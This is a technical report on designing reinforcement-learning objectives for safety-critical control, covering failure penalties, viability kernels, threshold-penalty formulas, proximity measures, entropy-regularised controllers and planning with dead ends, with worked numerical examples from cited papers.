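# Failure penalties and proximity measures in safety objectives

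## Failure states, unsafe states and three ways to discourage them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward, that follows each of its actions. Engineers use it to train the software that steers robots, drones and cars. The method does not treat a crash as bad in itself, so a controller that maximises reward avoids crashing only if a crash would lower its total reward or if some other component stops it. To discourage failures, a designer can subtract a large number from the reward for each one (a failure penalty), score the machine by its distance from a hazard or a destination (a proximity measure), or leave the reward alone and add a separate check on what the machine does.

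### States, rewards and value

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For a car, it would include the car's position and speed and the location of everything nearby. An *action* is something the machine can do next, such as braking, and a *controller* (most papers say policy) is the rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the designer's reward function returns a number.

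What the controller maximises is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value when γ is 0.99 and almost none when γ is 0.5. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. For example, one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

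The *value function* V(s) is the best return obtainable from state s. It obeys a recursive rule,

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. (Where chance plays a part, an average over the possible next states replaces V(s′).) An optimal controller picks an action that reaches this maximum in every state. Its choice now therefore depends on the value of the states next door, whose values depend on their own neighbours, and so a number attached to a disaster can change behaviour many steps before the disaster.

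*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) uses a toy world small enough to work through by hand. A spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity pulls harder near the ground. The ship has five possible states, and state 5 is a crash. At each step it can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or fall. In state 3, only one action keeps the ship in the air permanently, and the ship can no longer climb back to states 1 and 2.

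Suppose the ship's task is to take pictures, and closer pictures are worth more, so it earns 1 point for each step in state 3 and 6 points for a step in state 4. Suppose also that a ship dropping out of state 3 spends one step in state 4, then crashes and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, hovering in state 3 forever returns 10 points and dropping returns 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the optimal controller hovers. With γ = 0.5, hovering returns 2 and dropping returns 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, so the optimal controller crashes the ship. The optimisation works correctly in both cases. The ship loses nothing by crashing except the points for later pictures, and at the lower discount factor those points are worth too little to make hovering optimal.

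### Failure states and unviable states

A designer first has to specify the *failure set*, which is the set of states that the machine must never enter. Each state in it is a *failure state*. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of safe control for robots, gives as examples a car leaving the highway, a drone falling out of the sky and a robotic prosthesis forcing its user's joint past its range of motion. Listing such failures is usually easier than the rest of the designer's task.

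The harder problem is that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The first will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once, while the second still has room to slow down. A list of failure states treats the two cars alike, since neither has hit anyone yet. The paper calls the first car's state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a failure state but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. This report uses the term *unviable state* instead. An *unsafe state* is either a failure state or an unviable state.

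Robotics has its own term for the same idea, the inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses it for states from which every path the vehicle can physically fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. Fixed-wing aircraft are a good example because they cannot stop in mid-air. A plane that enters a valley too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of may fly normally for another minute before it crashes.

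Every state that is not unsafe belongs to the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. In the spaceship world, the kernel is states 1, 2 and 3. State 4 is unviable and state 5 is the failure. State 3 belongs to the kernel even though the ship can never move up from it, because the ship can avoid failure by staying there. So the fatal decision in the camera example is to leave state 3, because nothing the controller does in state 4 can prevent failure.

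Forbidding only the failure states is therefore not enough. Take the rule "never choose an action whose next state is a failure". A car speeding towards a pedestrian can obey this rule at every step until it is so close that every available action leads to a collision. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes this difficulty, noting that a constraint to stay out of the failure set at each step may eventually become impossible to satisfy. The rule "never leave the viability kernel" avoids the problem, because every state in the kernel has, by definition, at least one action that keeps the system in the kernel. A controller that starts inside the kernel can therefore obey this rule for ever.

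Designers rarely know where the kernel ends, though. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the failure states but not the irrecoverable ones, since that would require knowing how the system moves. An accurate model makes it possible in principle to compute the kernel, but the computation required by the standard numerical method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the method's limit at about six continuous variables, far fewer than a car in traffic has. Any workable safety device therefore starts from a description of failure and has to get the controller to respect an unspecified boundary some way before it.

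The number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and failing can vary widely, but Thomas and colleagues assume it has a fixed upper limit. For a car braking towards an obstacle, the time it takes to stop completely gives such a limit. The assumption rules out systems that are certain to fail but can take arbitrarily long to do so. It also matters for the size of penalties, because discounting shrinks a penalty with each step between the decision that caused the failure and the failure itself.

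The definitions so far suit a world without chance, where an action always has the same result. Once there is randomness, "can avoid failure" needs a qualifier, and authors choose different ones:

- Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, ask for avoidance with probability 1 at all times.
- Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a controller that avoids failure whatever an adversary does with the disturbances, such as wind, that the model allows.
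- *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) settles for a high probability, 1 − δ, over a finite number of steps T.

The choice of definition matters if every action in every state carries some small chance of disaster, as driving arguably does. Under the first definition, the kernel is then empty, so a controller has no set of states to stay inside. The third definition still gives a non-empty kernel, but it calls a state viable even when failure from it remains possible.

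### Three devices

To add a *failure penalty* to the objective, the designer subtracts a positive number p from the reward whenever the machine reaches a failure state, and changes nothing else. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), which trains a car to follow traffic through junctions, sets the collision term at −50 and ends the episode after a collision. The designer does not have to locate the unviable states, because the value function propagates the penalty back to them. If the camera ship has a penalty of 20 for crashing and γ = 0.5, the value of state 4 falls from 6 to 6 − 0.5 × 20 = −4. Dropping out of state 3 then returns 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, compared with 2 for hovering, so the ship stays up. Any penalty above 8 has that effect in this toy world, so 8 is its threshold penalty.

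A *proximity measure* replaces the yes-or-no event of failure with a score computed from distance. The junction controller also has one, a reward term based on time to collision, which is the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed or lane. The less time remains, the more negative the reward. One reason to use such scores is that they distinguish cases that a crash count treats as the same. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) points out that collision records can't rank two drives that both ended without a collision. Another reason is that crashes can be rare. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of highway merging, bases its safety cost on the distance to the nearest vehicle because crashes seldom happen in short simulations and near misses happen often. Control theorists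 often use the *signed distance* to the failure set, which is positive outside the set, zero at its edge and negative inside. Distance can also be measured to a goal instead of a hazard, as when a designer scores a delivery robot by how close it gets to the door. Such a score has no term for the hazard, so the score after a crash depends only on where the crash leaves the robot.

The third device is a separate check, either a *constraint* or a *safety filter*. A constraint gives the controller a second signal, a cost, alongside the reward. The controller must then maximise expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d that the designer sets. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. A safety filter leaves the objective unchanged. It checks each action the controller proposes while the machine is running and replaces any that are unsafe. *Physical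 AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, argues for using a filter as well as a constraint, because a limit on expected cost applies to an average over many possible runs and cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe. Rao and colleagues note that filters rely on knowledge of the system from before the task begins.

Real designs combine these methods. *BAP-SRL* (2026), a motion planner for road junctions, puts a collision penalty and a risk term in the reward, then adds two separate cost signals, one that registers only collisions and one that grows as the car enters high-risk states. The highway-merging study uses its distance score in a run-time check. If a proposed action breaks the active safety condition, the system instead executes the action with the lowest predicted proximity risk. A designer can therefore use a distance in a reward, a constraint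 or a filter. It is useful to check both how a system measures danger and where it uses that measurement, because a poor choice of either can still let the machine crash.

Which of these devices make a reward-maximising controller avoid catastrophe, under what assumptions, and with how much loss of performance? Designers already use them without a settled answer. The junction study justifies its penalty of −50 by the severity of a collision and by similar figures in earlier models, and Massiani and colleagues observe in *Safe Value Functions* that designers generally treat the size of the penalty as a heuristic. Performance matters because a machine can trivially avoid failure by doing nothing. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

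## How large a failure penalty must be

How large a failure penalty must be depends on what else the controller can gain or lose. Suppose a delivery robot is 100 steps from its destination and one step from the edge of a loading dock. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, arriving gives 1, and driving off the dock ends the task with a penalty p. Without discounting, a delivery returns 1 − 100 × 0.1 = −9, while driving off the dock returns −0.1 − p, so the optimal controller drives off the dock at once for any penalty below 8.9. A penalty of 5 is therefore too small, even though it is five times the reward for arriving.

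The threshold also depends on where the robot starts. From 20 steps away, a delivery returns −1, so any penalty above 0.9 is enough. A penalty of 5 would therefore be large enough in every test that starts near the destination but too small on long trips. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, costs late in a long journey count for less, so the threshold from 100 steps away drops to about 5.9.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) uses the same step cost and goal reward in a small world with a lava square. It explains the problem using an even smaller world, where each move costs 1. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state and the other leads to the goal in two moves. If entering the unsafe state costs only the usual 1, the optimal controller enters it because that saves a move. If the penalty is anything above 2, the optimal controller goes to the goal instead.

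They also give a general bound, which in a world without chance is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, multiplied by the longest time a controller can take and still finish. For the two-move world this gives 1 × 2 = 2, exactly the threshold. For the delivery robot, if no route takes more than 100 steps, it gives 1.1 × 100 = 110, about twelve times what is needed. The bound is loose here because it has to work for every task with rewards between −0.1 and 1, and some of those tasks make falling more attractive than this one does.

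Early termination can cause trouble in practice too. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point behind two pillars. The arm lost 0.05 points plus the remaining distance to the goal at each step, and 0.2 points for a collision. In preliminary runs, a collision also ended the episode, and the controller that had no reward term for distance to the pillars ended up colliding every time. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. The penalties may explain it, because the fixed 0.05 penalty alone adds up to 5 points over a full episode of 100 steps, so an arm that has not yet found the goal loses less by hitting a pillar early. However, reaching the goal earned a bonus of 5 points, so crashing was probably not the optimum.

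### Why a finite threshold exists

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite threshold penalty also exists in much more general settings than such small worlds. They assume a deterministic world and, like Thomas and colleagues, a maximum time T from any unviable state to failure. Their proof relies on the condition that every unsafe state is worth less than every viable state.

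A failure penalty is large enough if it makes every viable state worth more than every unsafe one. If a controller starts in the viability kernel and later leaves it, a second controller could copy it until just before it leaves and then act safely. Both collect the same rewards up to the split, after which the first continues from an unsafe state and the second from a viable one. Because the viable state is worth more, the second controller earns the higher return, so leaving the kernel can't have been optimal.

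The penalty's job is to push the value of the unsafe states down far enough. In continuous time, a *planning horizon* τ takes the place of the discount factor: a reward that arrives after a delay t keeps e^(−t/τ) of its value. (The two are related by γ = e^(−1/τ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.) Let R be the highest reward per unit of time available in any unsafe state. Then no unsafe state can be worth more than

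Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − p e^(−T/τ).

The first part is the most that the controller can earn before it fails. The second is the penalty, shrunk by the longest possible delay. Let V_min be the value of the worst viable state under the best safe controller. Requiring the expression above to be less than V_min, and solving for p, gives the threshold:

p* = (Rτ − V_min) e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

Each term has a plain meaning:

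- Rτ is what an unsafe state would be worth if its best reward went on for ever. The more a controller can earn on the way to a failure, the larger the penalty has to be.
- V_min measures how unpleasant safe behaviour can get. For the delivery robot it is the value of the point farthest from the destination. A low V_min raises the threshold.
- e^(T/τ) compensates for discounting. If the time to failure equals the planning horizon, the factor is about 2.7. At three times the horizon it is 20, and at ten times it is 22,000.
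- The final −Rτ lowers the threshold a little, because failure also puts an end to the earnings.

The formula's most important practical lesson is that, because of the exponential factor, the penalty must be enormous if failure takes much longer than the planning horizon.

Above the threshold, the size of the penalty makes no difference to the optimal controller. A controller that never fails never pays, so the value of each viable state is the same whether p is just above p* or a million times larger. The penalised problem then has the same solutions as the problem of maximising reward while never failing. This is an unusual property for a term in an objective. If a designer raises the cost of fuel, the machine drives differently at every price, whereas a failure penalty stops having any effect once it is large enough. (Very large penalties do cause numerical trouble during learning.)

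When the penalty is above the threshold, a gap also opens between the values of viable and unsafe states. A cut-off inside this gap is enough to recover the viability kernel from the value function, even though nobody specified the unviable states beforehand. If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty is large enough and the cut-off is zero.

For worlds that move in separate steps, the formula becomes

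p* = [ R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

Here R_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead to a viable state, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the system in the kernel. The formula guarantees safety but can set the penalty higher than necessary. If γ = 0.5 and the camera ship also earns 1 point per step in states 1 and 2, then R and R_out are 6, R_in is 1, V_min is 2 and T is 1. The formula then gives a penalty of 34, although any penalty above 8 keeps the ship in the air. The excess comes from combining worst cases that never occur together. For instance, the formula allows for an action that earns 6 points as it leaves the kernel, but the ship earns only 1 when it drops out of state 3.

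### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues work through an example in which the continuous formula is exact. A robot moves along a shelf of length L at speed v. It loses 1 point per unit of time, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it crosses the near edge, it falls for a time T, gaining 1 point per unit of time, and then breaks on the floor. The floor is the failure state, and every point in the air is unviable.

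Suppose the shelf has length 1, the robot's speed is 0.2 and the planning horizon is 1. The incentive to jump is strongest at the edge, five time units from the far end. Driving to the far end has a value of e^(−5) − 1, or about −0.993. If the fall lasts 1 time unit and the failure penalty is p, jumping has a value of (1 − e^(−1)) − p e^(−1), or about 0.632 − 0.368p. The two values are equal when p is about 4.4, so the robot stays on the shelf if the penalty is larger.

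If the fall lasts 3 time units instead, the robot earns more on the way down and discounting shrinks the penalty to 5% of its size. The threshold is then about 39. Tripling the delay has made the required penalty almost nine times larger. Other horizons, put into the same formula, give the following thresholds:

| Planning horizon | Threshold if the fall lasts 1 | Threshold if the fall lasts 3 |
|---|---|---|
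| 0.25 | 27 | 81,400 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 403 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 39 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 15 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 8.8 |

A longer horizon usually lowers the threshold, and for the long fall it lowers it a great deal. But in the middle column the threshold starts to rise again, because a longer horizon gives more weight both to the penalty and to the points lost on the drive to the far end, and the latter favors jumping. With no discounting, the thresholds would be 6 and 8, which is the 5 points lost on the drive plus the 1 or 3 points gained from the fall.

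Applying the penalty earlier avoids the need for a huge one. If the designer penalises crossing the edge instead of hitting the floor, and ends the episode there, T becomes zero and the threshold drops to about 1 however long the fall lasts. Massiani and colleagues also conclude that where one unviable state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first. However, the designer then has to know that the first state is unviable.

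Positive rewards in unsafe states also raise the threshold, as do negative rewards in viable states, and the shelf has both. Negative rewards in unsafe states and positive rewards in viable ones never raise it. If a designer rewards only success, and success is possible only inside the kernel, any penalty above zero is enough. Large penalties are usually necessary because of the extra rewards designers add to speed up learning. In a satellite model from the same paper, a badly placed reward of 1 raised the required penalty to 111.

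### A bound from the range of rewards

The formula for p* contains V_min, which a designer can't normally know before solving the problem. Thomas and colleagues derived a bound that uses only the lowest and highest possible rewards (r_min and r_max), the discount factor, and the maximum number of steps to failure (H).

In their setup a failed machine stays in the failure state for ever and pays a cost C at every step. Suppose that the controller takes an unsafe action. At best it earns r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever, for a total of

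[ r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ).

If it takes a safe action, it can avoid failure for ever after, and the worst that can happen is that it earns r_min at every step. That is worth r_min/(1 − γ). Safe actions are always better if the first total is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106. The machine receives this penalty at every step for ever, whereas it receives the penalty p in *Safe Value Functions* only once. Dividing C by 1 − γ gives the equivalent single penalty, which must exceed about 10.6. Thomas and colleagues' program applies the penalty in this single form. Using 0.106 as the single penalty would make it a hundred times too small.

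When both penalties are expressed as one-time amounts, the two results are closely related. If we replace V_min in the continuous formula with the lowest possible value, that of receiving r_min forever, the threshold becomes τ[(R − r_min)e^(T/τ) − R], which has the same form as the bound on C. This substitution may raise the threshold only slightly. For the shelf robot with a fall of length 1, it gives 4.44, while the exact threshold is 4.42.

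The bound also shows why negative rewards at each step are dangerous. If γ and H stay the same but rewards run from −1 to 0, the required single penalty rises from 10.6 to 110.6, although the gap between the best and worst reward hasn't changed. With negative rewards, a crash spares the machine further losses, and the penalty has to outweigh that benefit. Positive rewards give the machine a reason to survive even without a penalty, because a crash ends them. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, Thomas and colleagues removed the constant bonus that the standard versions of some tasks give for staying upright, so that the task reward wouldn't implicitly encode safety.

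The weak point in applying the bound is the choice of H. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps, found that 10 worked slightly better and used it throughout, but did not measure how long their robots take to fall. If a robot can stumble for 30 steps before an unavoidable fall, the required one-time penalty is 35.2, and a penalty of 10.6 is no longer guaranteed to be large enough. Their program also estimates r_min and r_max from the rewards seen so far, so the calculated penalty can be too small until a rare large reward has been seen.

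### Exact penalty functions

Optimisation researchers studied penalties with finite thresholds long before anyone applied them to learning robots. In *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II*, Dolgopolik (2019) calls a penalty function *exact* if, above some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same best solutions as the original constrained problem.

Many natural penalties are not exact. Suppose the task is to make x as large as possible without exceeding 1. If the penalty is λ times the excess, then for any λ above 1 the best choice is x = 1. If the penalty is λ times the square of the excess, the best choice is x = 1 + 1/(2λ), which exceeds the limit for every finite λ. For example, it is 1.05 when λ is 10 and 1.005 when λ is 100. The square is almost flat near zero, so a tiny violation increases x by more than it increases the penalty.

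In general, smooth penalties such as squares typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, and a finite weight works only for certain penalties with a kink at the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof for the convex case, where the weight has to exceed the *Lagrange multiplier*. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable score would improve if the limit were loosened slightly, and it equals 1 in the example. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to apply the idea to reinforcement learning with limits on expected cost.

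A failure penalty has a jump where these penalties have a kink. Once a controller leaves the kernel, it fails within a bounded time T, so the penalty discounted to the moment of leaving is at least p·γ^T, however slight the violation. Dolgopolik shows that this kind of gap makes exactness easy to establish, because if every violation incurs at least some fixed penalty, a large enough weight makes every violation worse than satisfying the constraint.

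Penalties that depend on how badly a path breaks a limit need more care. For linear systems with convex limits, Dolgopolik proves that a penalty based on the worst violation along the path is exact, provided that some path stays strictly inside the limits. For nonlinear systems, he proves this only near a given solution and under further conditions. Exactness is harder still to guarantee when the penalty depends on the violation summed over time, because a very brief violation adds very little to the sum. A designer who replaces a fixed penalty for each failure with one proportional to its severity may therefore lose the guarantee that a finite penalty is enough.

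### What the guarantees assume

Both theorems assume a complete list of failure states. A failure missing from the list carries no penalty, whatever the value of p. Massiani and colleagues also assume that nothing more happens after a failure. If the machine can carry on and earn rewards afterwards, the threshold is still finite but higher, because the penalty must also cancel those later rewards.

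The bounded time to failure is a stronger assumption than it looks. Engineers usually model machines with smooth equations, in which nearly identical states behave almost identically, so a machine that starts near the edge of the kernel can take a very long time to fail. Suppose a balancing robot has tilted slightly too far to recover, and its excess tilt grows by a factor of e every second until it hits the ground at an excess tilt of 1. The fall takes 6.9 seconds from an excess of a thousandth and 13.8 seconds from a millionth. With a planning horizon of one second, the exponential factor in p* is a thousand in the first case and a million in the second. The factor keeps growing as the initial excess shrinks, so no single penalty is large enough for every starting point.

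Massiani and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and argue that the smooth models are wrong on this point. One common model of walking implies that a person could need infinitely many steps to complete an unavoidable fall, which nobody has ever seen. In another example, a model of a landing honeybee has it slow down so that it never touches the surface, whereas real bees land because they stick their legs out. The argument is reasonable for machines that fail quickly, and a simulation with finitely many states always satisfies the assumption. The theorem does not apply to a smooth model taken at face value, but this does not show that penalties fail there. Massiani and colleagues leave the search for a suitable condition to future work.

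Both main results also exclude randomness. The equivalence in *Safe Value Functions* applies only when all failures are forbidden, not when failures are allowed up to a set rate.

The last assumption is that the controller is optimal. In practice a neural network estimates the values, and changing its estimate for one state changes its estimates for others. A large penalty outside the kernel can then distort the estimated values inside it, which the proof treats as independent of the penalty. Massiani and colleagues call it an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in this case. To narrow the gap, Thomas and colleagues extended their proof to a program that uses a learned model to predict a set of possible next states and always plans for the worst of them. The program they tested averages over its predictions instead, because planning for the worst made it explore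 too little, so the extended proof doesn't cover it.

Hao's robot arm gives some idea of how a larger penalty affects a trained network. After the preliminary runs, Hao let episodes continue after a collision and applied a penalty of 0.2 for each step spent inside a pillar. The arm then passed the pillars with an average clearance of 9.6 mm. Hao retrained it with penalties of 5 and 10, which are 25 and 50 times larger. At a penalty of 5 the clearance was 9.9 mm. At 10 it was 17.3 mm, and the share of episodes with a collision fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only three of the ten training runs kept more than 20 mm away. Hao also tested the controllers on pillars with a radius of 55 mm, having trained them only on pillars with a radius of 30 mm. The arm reached the goal without a collision in 9.5% of these episodes with the original penalty, 8.8% with a penalty of 5 and 18% with a penalty of 10.

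The theory predicts something close to this. A path that misses a pillar by a millimetre incurs no penalty, however large p is, so in a deterministic environment a larger p gives the arm no reason to keep further away. Hao's pillars drift slightly at random, which may explain why the largest penalty had some effect. In the environment where the controller trained, a failure penalty above the threshold prevents the failures that the designer listed, but it does not create a safety margin for a different environment.

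### Controllers that keep some randomness

Some popular learning algorithms, including soft actor-critic, maximize return plus a bonus for *entropy*, rather than return alone. Entropy measures how evenly the controller spreads its probability over the available actions. The bonus is usually meant to make the controller try more things while it learns. The *temperature*, written α, sets the weight of the bonus.

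The exactness result no longer holds after this small change, because no finite penalty makes such a controller completely safe, as Massiani and colleagues show in *Viability of Future Actions*. The optimal controller chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value, including future entropy bonuses, and α is the temperature. This probability is never zero. Suppose the controller has one safe and one unsafe action, and the penalty makes the unsafe one worse by 5 points. At a temperature of 1, the controller still picks the unsafe action 0.67% of the time, so over 1,000 such choices it's almost certain to pick it at least once. If the difference is 10 points, the chance over 1,000 choices falls to about 4%.

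Two weaker guarantees still hold. First, for any small probability δ, there is a finite penalty above which the controller assigns a probability of at most δ to each action that would leave the kernel. The penalty in the proof grows in proportion to the temperature. It grows only slowly as δ shrinks, by the same amount for each tenfold reduction. Second, above a finite penalty, a controller that always takes the most likely action in each state is safe. Engineers often switch off the randomness after training and deploy this version, so the result covers a common case. It does not apply during training, when the controller still takes random actions.

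The entropy bonus can offset the failure penalty. In a grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that any fixed penalty becomes too small if the temperature is raised far enough. The controller keeps collecting entropy bonuses after it falls, so a high enough temperature makes falling acceptable despite the penalty. A designer who raises the temperature should therefore raise the penalty too.

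If the penalty is large enough, however, the entropy bonus can keep the controller farther from failure than the penalty alone would. Near a failure, the controller has to avoid unsafe actions, so it has fewer to choose from and collects less entropy. It collects more in states where most actions are harmless, and these tend to be farther from danger. Massiani and colleagues support this explanation with experiments and leave a formal proof to later work.

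They tested it first on a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tips beyond 90 degrees, with a penalty of 90. The reward favoured an angle of 40 degrees, which the motor is too weak to hold. They trained 25 controllers at each temperature without disturbance, took the most likely action in each state, and then added random errors to the motor commands. With errors of up to half the motor's maximum, controllers trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with 96% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.3. The more robust controllers kept the pendulum more upright, and so earned less reward.

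A simulated one-legged hopping robot showed a similar pattern, though results varied widely between training runs. With errors of up to half the maximum command, average success rose from 31% at a temperature of 0.1 to 95% at 0.9, then dropped to 83% at 1.0. Even with no errors, the average at 1.0 was only 89%. Some of the hoppers trained at high temperatures stood still and collected the reward for staying upright instead of hopping. These experiments varied the temperature and held the penalty fixed, so they provide no evidence that a larger penalty makes a controller more robust.

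## Penalties when failure cannot be ruled out

The threshold penalty of Massiani and colleagues works because some controller never fails and so never pays it. If every controller has some chance of failing, every controller pays something. One that spends c on average and fails with probability f has an expected total cost of

c + f·p,

where p is the failure penalty. (This section mostly counts costs, so lower totals are better.) The penalty has become a price, and the optimal controller takes a higher chance of failure whenever that saves enough elsewhere.

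Suppose a factory manager has to choose between two production plans, where p is the penalty for failure. The expected cost of the first is 475 + 0.05p and that of the second is 90 + 0.1p, so the second is cheaper to run but fails twice as often. The expected costs are equal when p is 7,700. At a penalty of 5,000 the second plan has the lower expected cost, 590 compared with 725, and at a penalty of 10,000 the first plan does, 975 compared with 1,090.

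The figure of 7,700 is the extra cost of the reliable plan, 385, divided by the reduction in the chance of failure, 0.05. It does not depend on how bad a failure is. If engineers found a third plan that failed 4.9% of the time and cost 5,000, its switching point would be (5,000 − 475)/0.001, or about 4.5 million. A penalty large enough to justify the reliable plan could therefore be far too small to justify the third.

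### Putting a price on a dead end

Researchers in automated planning call a state from which the goal cannot be reached a *dead end*. This is similar to an unviable state but broader, since a robot stuck in a corner may be in a dead end even though it is unharmed. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), Kolobov, Mausam and Weld worked out what planning should mean when no controller is guaranteed to avoid dead ends. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and chance used throughout this report.) They treat finite and infinite penalties as separate problems.

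With a finite penalty, the obvious rule is that the controller pays p on reaching a dead end and then stops. This rule has an odd consequence. Suppose p is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and reaches the goal 1% of the time. The expected cost of that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which is worse than a dead end, although the goal is still within reach. Kolobov and colleagues point out that such a state can exist for any value of p. (For this particular state, any penalty above 101 removes the problem.)

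Their solution is to let the controller give up. The cost of a state becomes

J(s) = min{ p, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + the average of J(s′) ] },

so no state can cost more than p. This is equivalent to adding one more action to every state, which costs p and leads straight to the goal. The problem then has no dead ends left, and standard planning methods can solve it. The construction also makes plain what a finite penalty means, because failure is now something the controller can buy.

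Sometimes that is right. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone with an expensive ticket to a concert in another city, who has to fly there the same day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a scheduled flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the scheduled flight is the sensible choice. In the factory example, if the planner could also give up at the start, it would do so for any penalty below 100, choose the cheap plan for penalties between 100 and 7,700, and choose the reliable plan above that.

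In the finite version, the chance of success matters only through its effect on expected cost. In another of their examples, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the other costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With a penalty of 4 for failure, both have an expected cost of 3, so a controller that fails half the time is as optimal as one that never fails.

### Infinite penalties

Kolobov and colleagues' second case is an ascent of Mount Everest in which every route carries some risk of death and the climbers place infinite value on their lives. The expected cost of every route is then infinite, since 5% of infinity is no smaller than 10% of infinity. A careful plan and a reckless one get the same score, so the objective gives no basis for preferring the careful one.

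The way out is to ask what happens as a finite penalty grows. Controller 1 has a lower total than controller 2 when

c₁ + f₁p < c₂ + f₂p.

If controller 1 has a smaller chance of failure than controller 2 (f₁ < f₂), it ranks higher for every large enough penalty p, however much greater its cost. If the two chances are equal, the penalty terms cancel and the controller with the lower cost ranks higher at every p. So the only ranking that agrees with ever larger penalties compares the chance of failure first, and compares cost only when those chances are equal. This ranking is called *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

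Kolobov and colleagues define the infinite-penalty problem in this way. They score each controller by a pair of numbers, its probability of reaching the goal and its average cost over the runs that do reach it, and solve the problem in two stages:

1. For each state, find P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal that any controller can achieve.
2. Discard every action that does not achieve P*(s), multiply the probability of each remaining move from s to s′ by P*(s′)/P*(s), and find the cheapest controller in this altered world.

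The multiplication in the second stage gives the probability of each move among successful runs only. Dead ends have P* = 0, so this removes them and leaves an ordinary shortest-path problem.

In the Everest example, Kolobov and colleagues treat maximising the chance of reaching the summit as equivalent to minimising the chance of a fatal accident, which is true only if every attempt ends in one or the other. Climbers who turn back also fail to reach the summit, so in this model turning back is as bad as dying, and a route with a 1% chance of success is better than staying in camp. If the designer counts a safe return as a goal too, staying at home succeeds with certainty, and nobody climbs. A designer who wants the climbers to attempt the summit in good weather and turn back in bad weather has to assign a finite penalty to a fatal accident or limit its probability.

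### Whether a large finite penalty is enough

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov et al., 2012) stated in its Theorem 7 that a large finite penalty always gives the same controllers as an infinite one, but a correction on Microsoft's page for the paper withdraws the theorem as wrong. The equivalence would have been convenient because the finite problem is easier to solve.

The finite and infinite versions can rank plans differently however large the finite penalty is. Suppose plan A is a single action that costs 10 and reaches the goal half the time. Plan B starts with an action that costs 5 and reaches the goal 49% of the time. If that fails, a last resort costs another 100 and succeeds once in 51 attempts, bringing plan B's overall chance of success to 50%. On average, plan A costs 10 and plan B costs 56, so plan A is better under any large finite penalty. But successful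 runs of plan B cost only 7 on average, because few of them needed the last resort, which makes plan B better under the infinite version.

It is hard to see why anyone would want plan B. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017) consider only the controllers most likely to succeed, then choose the one with the lowest expected cost. This rule selects plan A if the expected cost includes costs incurred during failed runs. In the factory example, it selects the reliable plan without anyone having to set a failure penalty.

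A weaker version of the theorem holds when there are finitely many states and actions. There are then finitely many controllers that always take the same action in the same state. Each pair of these controllers has at most one switching point, the penalty at which their ranking changes, so there is a largest switching point. Any penalty above it makes the optimal controller as likely to succeed as possible.

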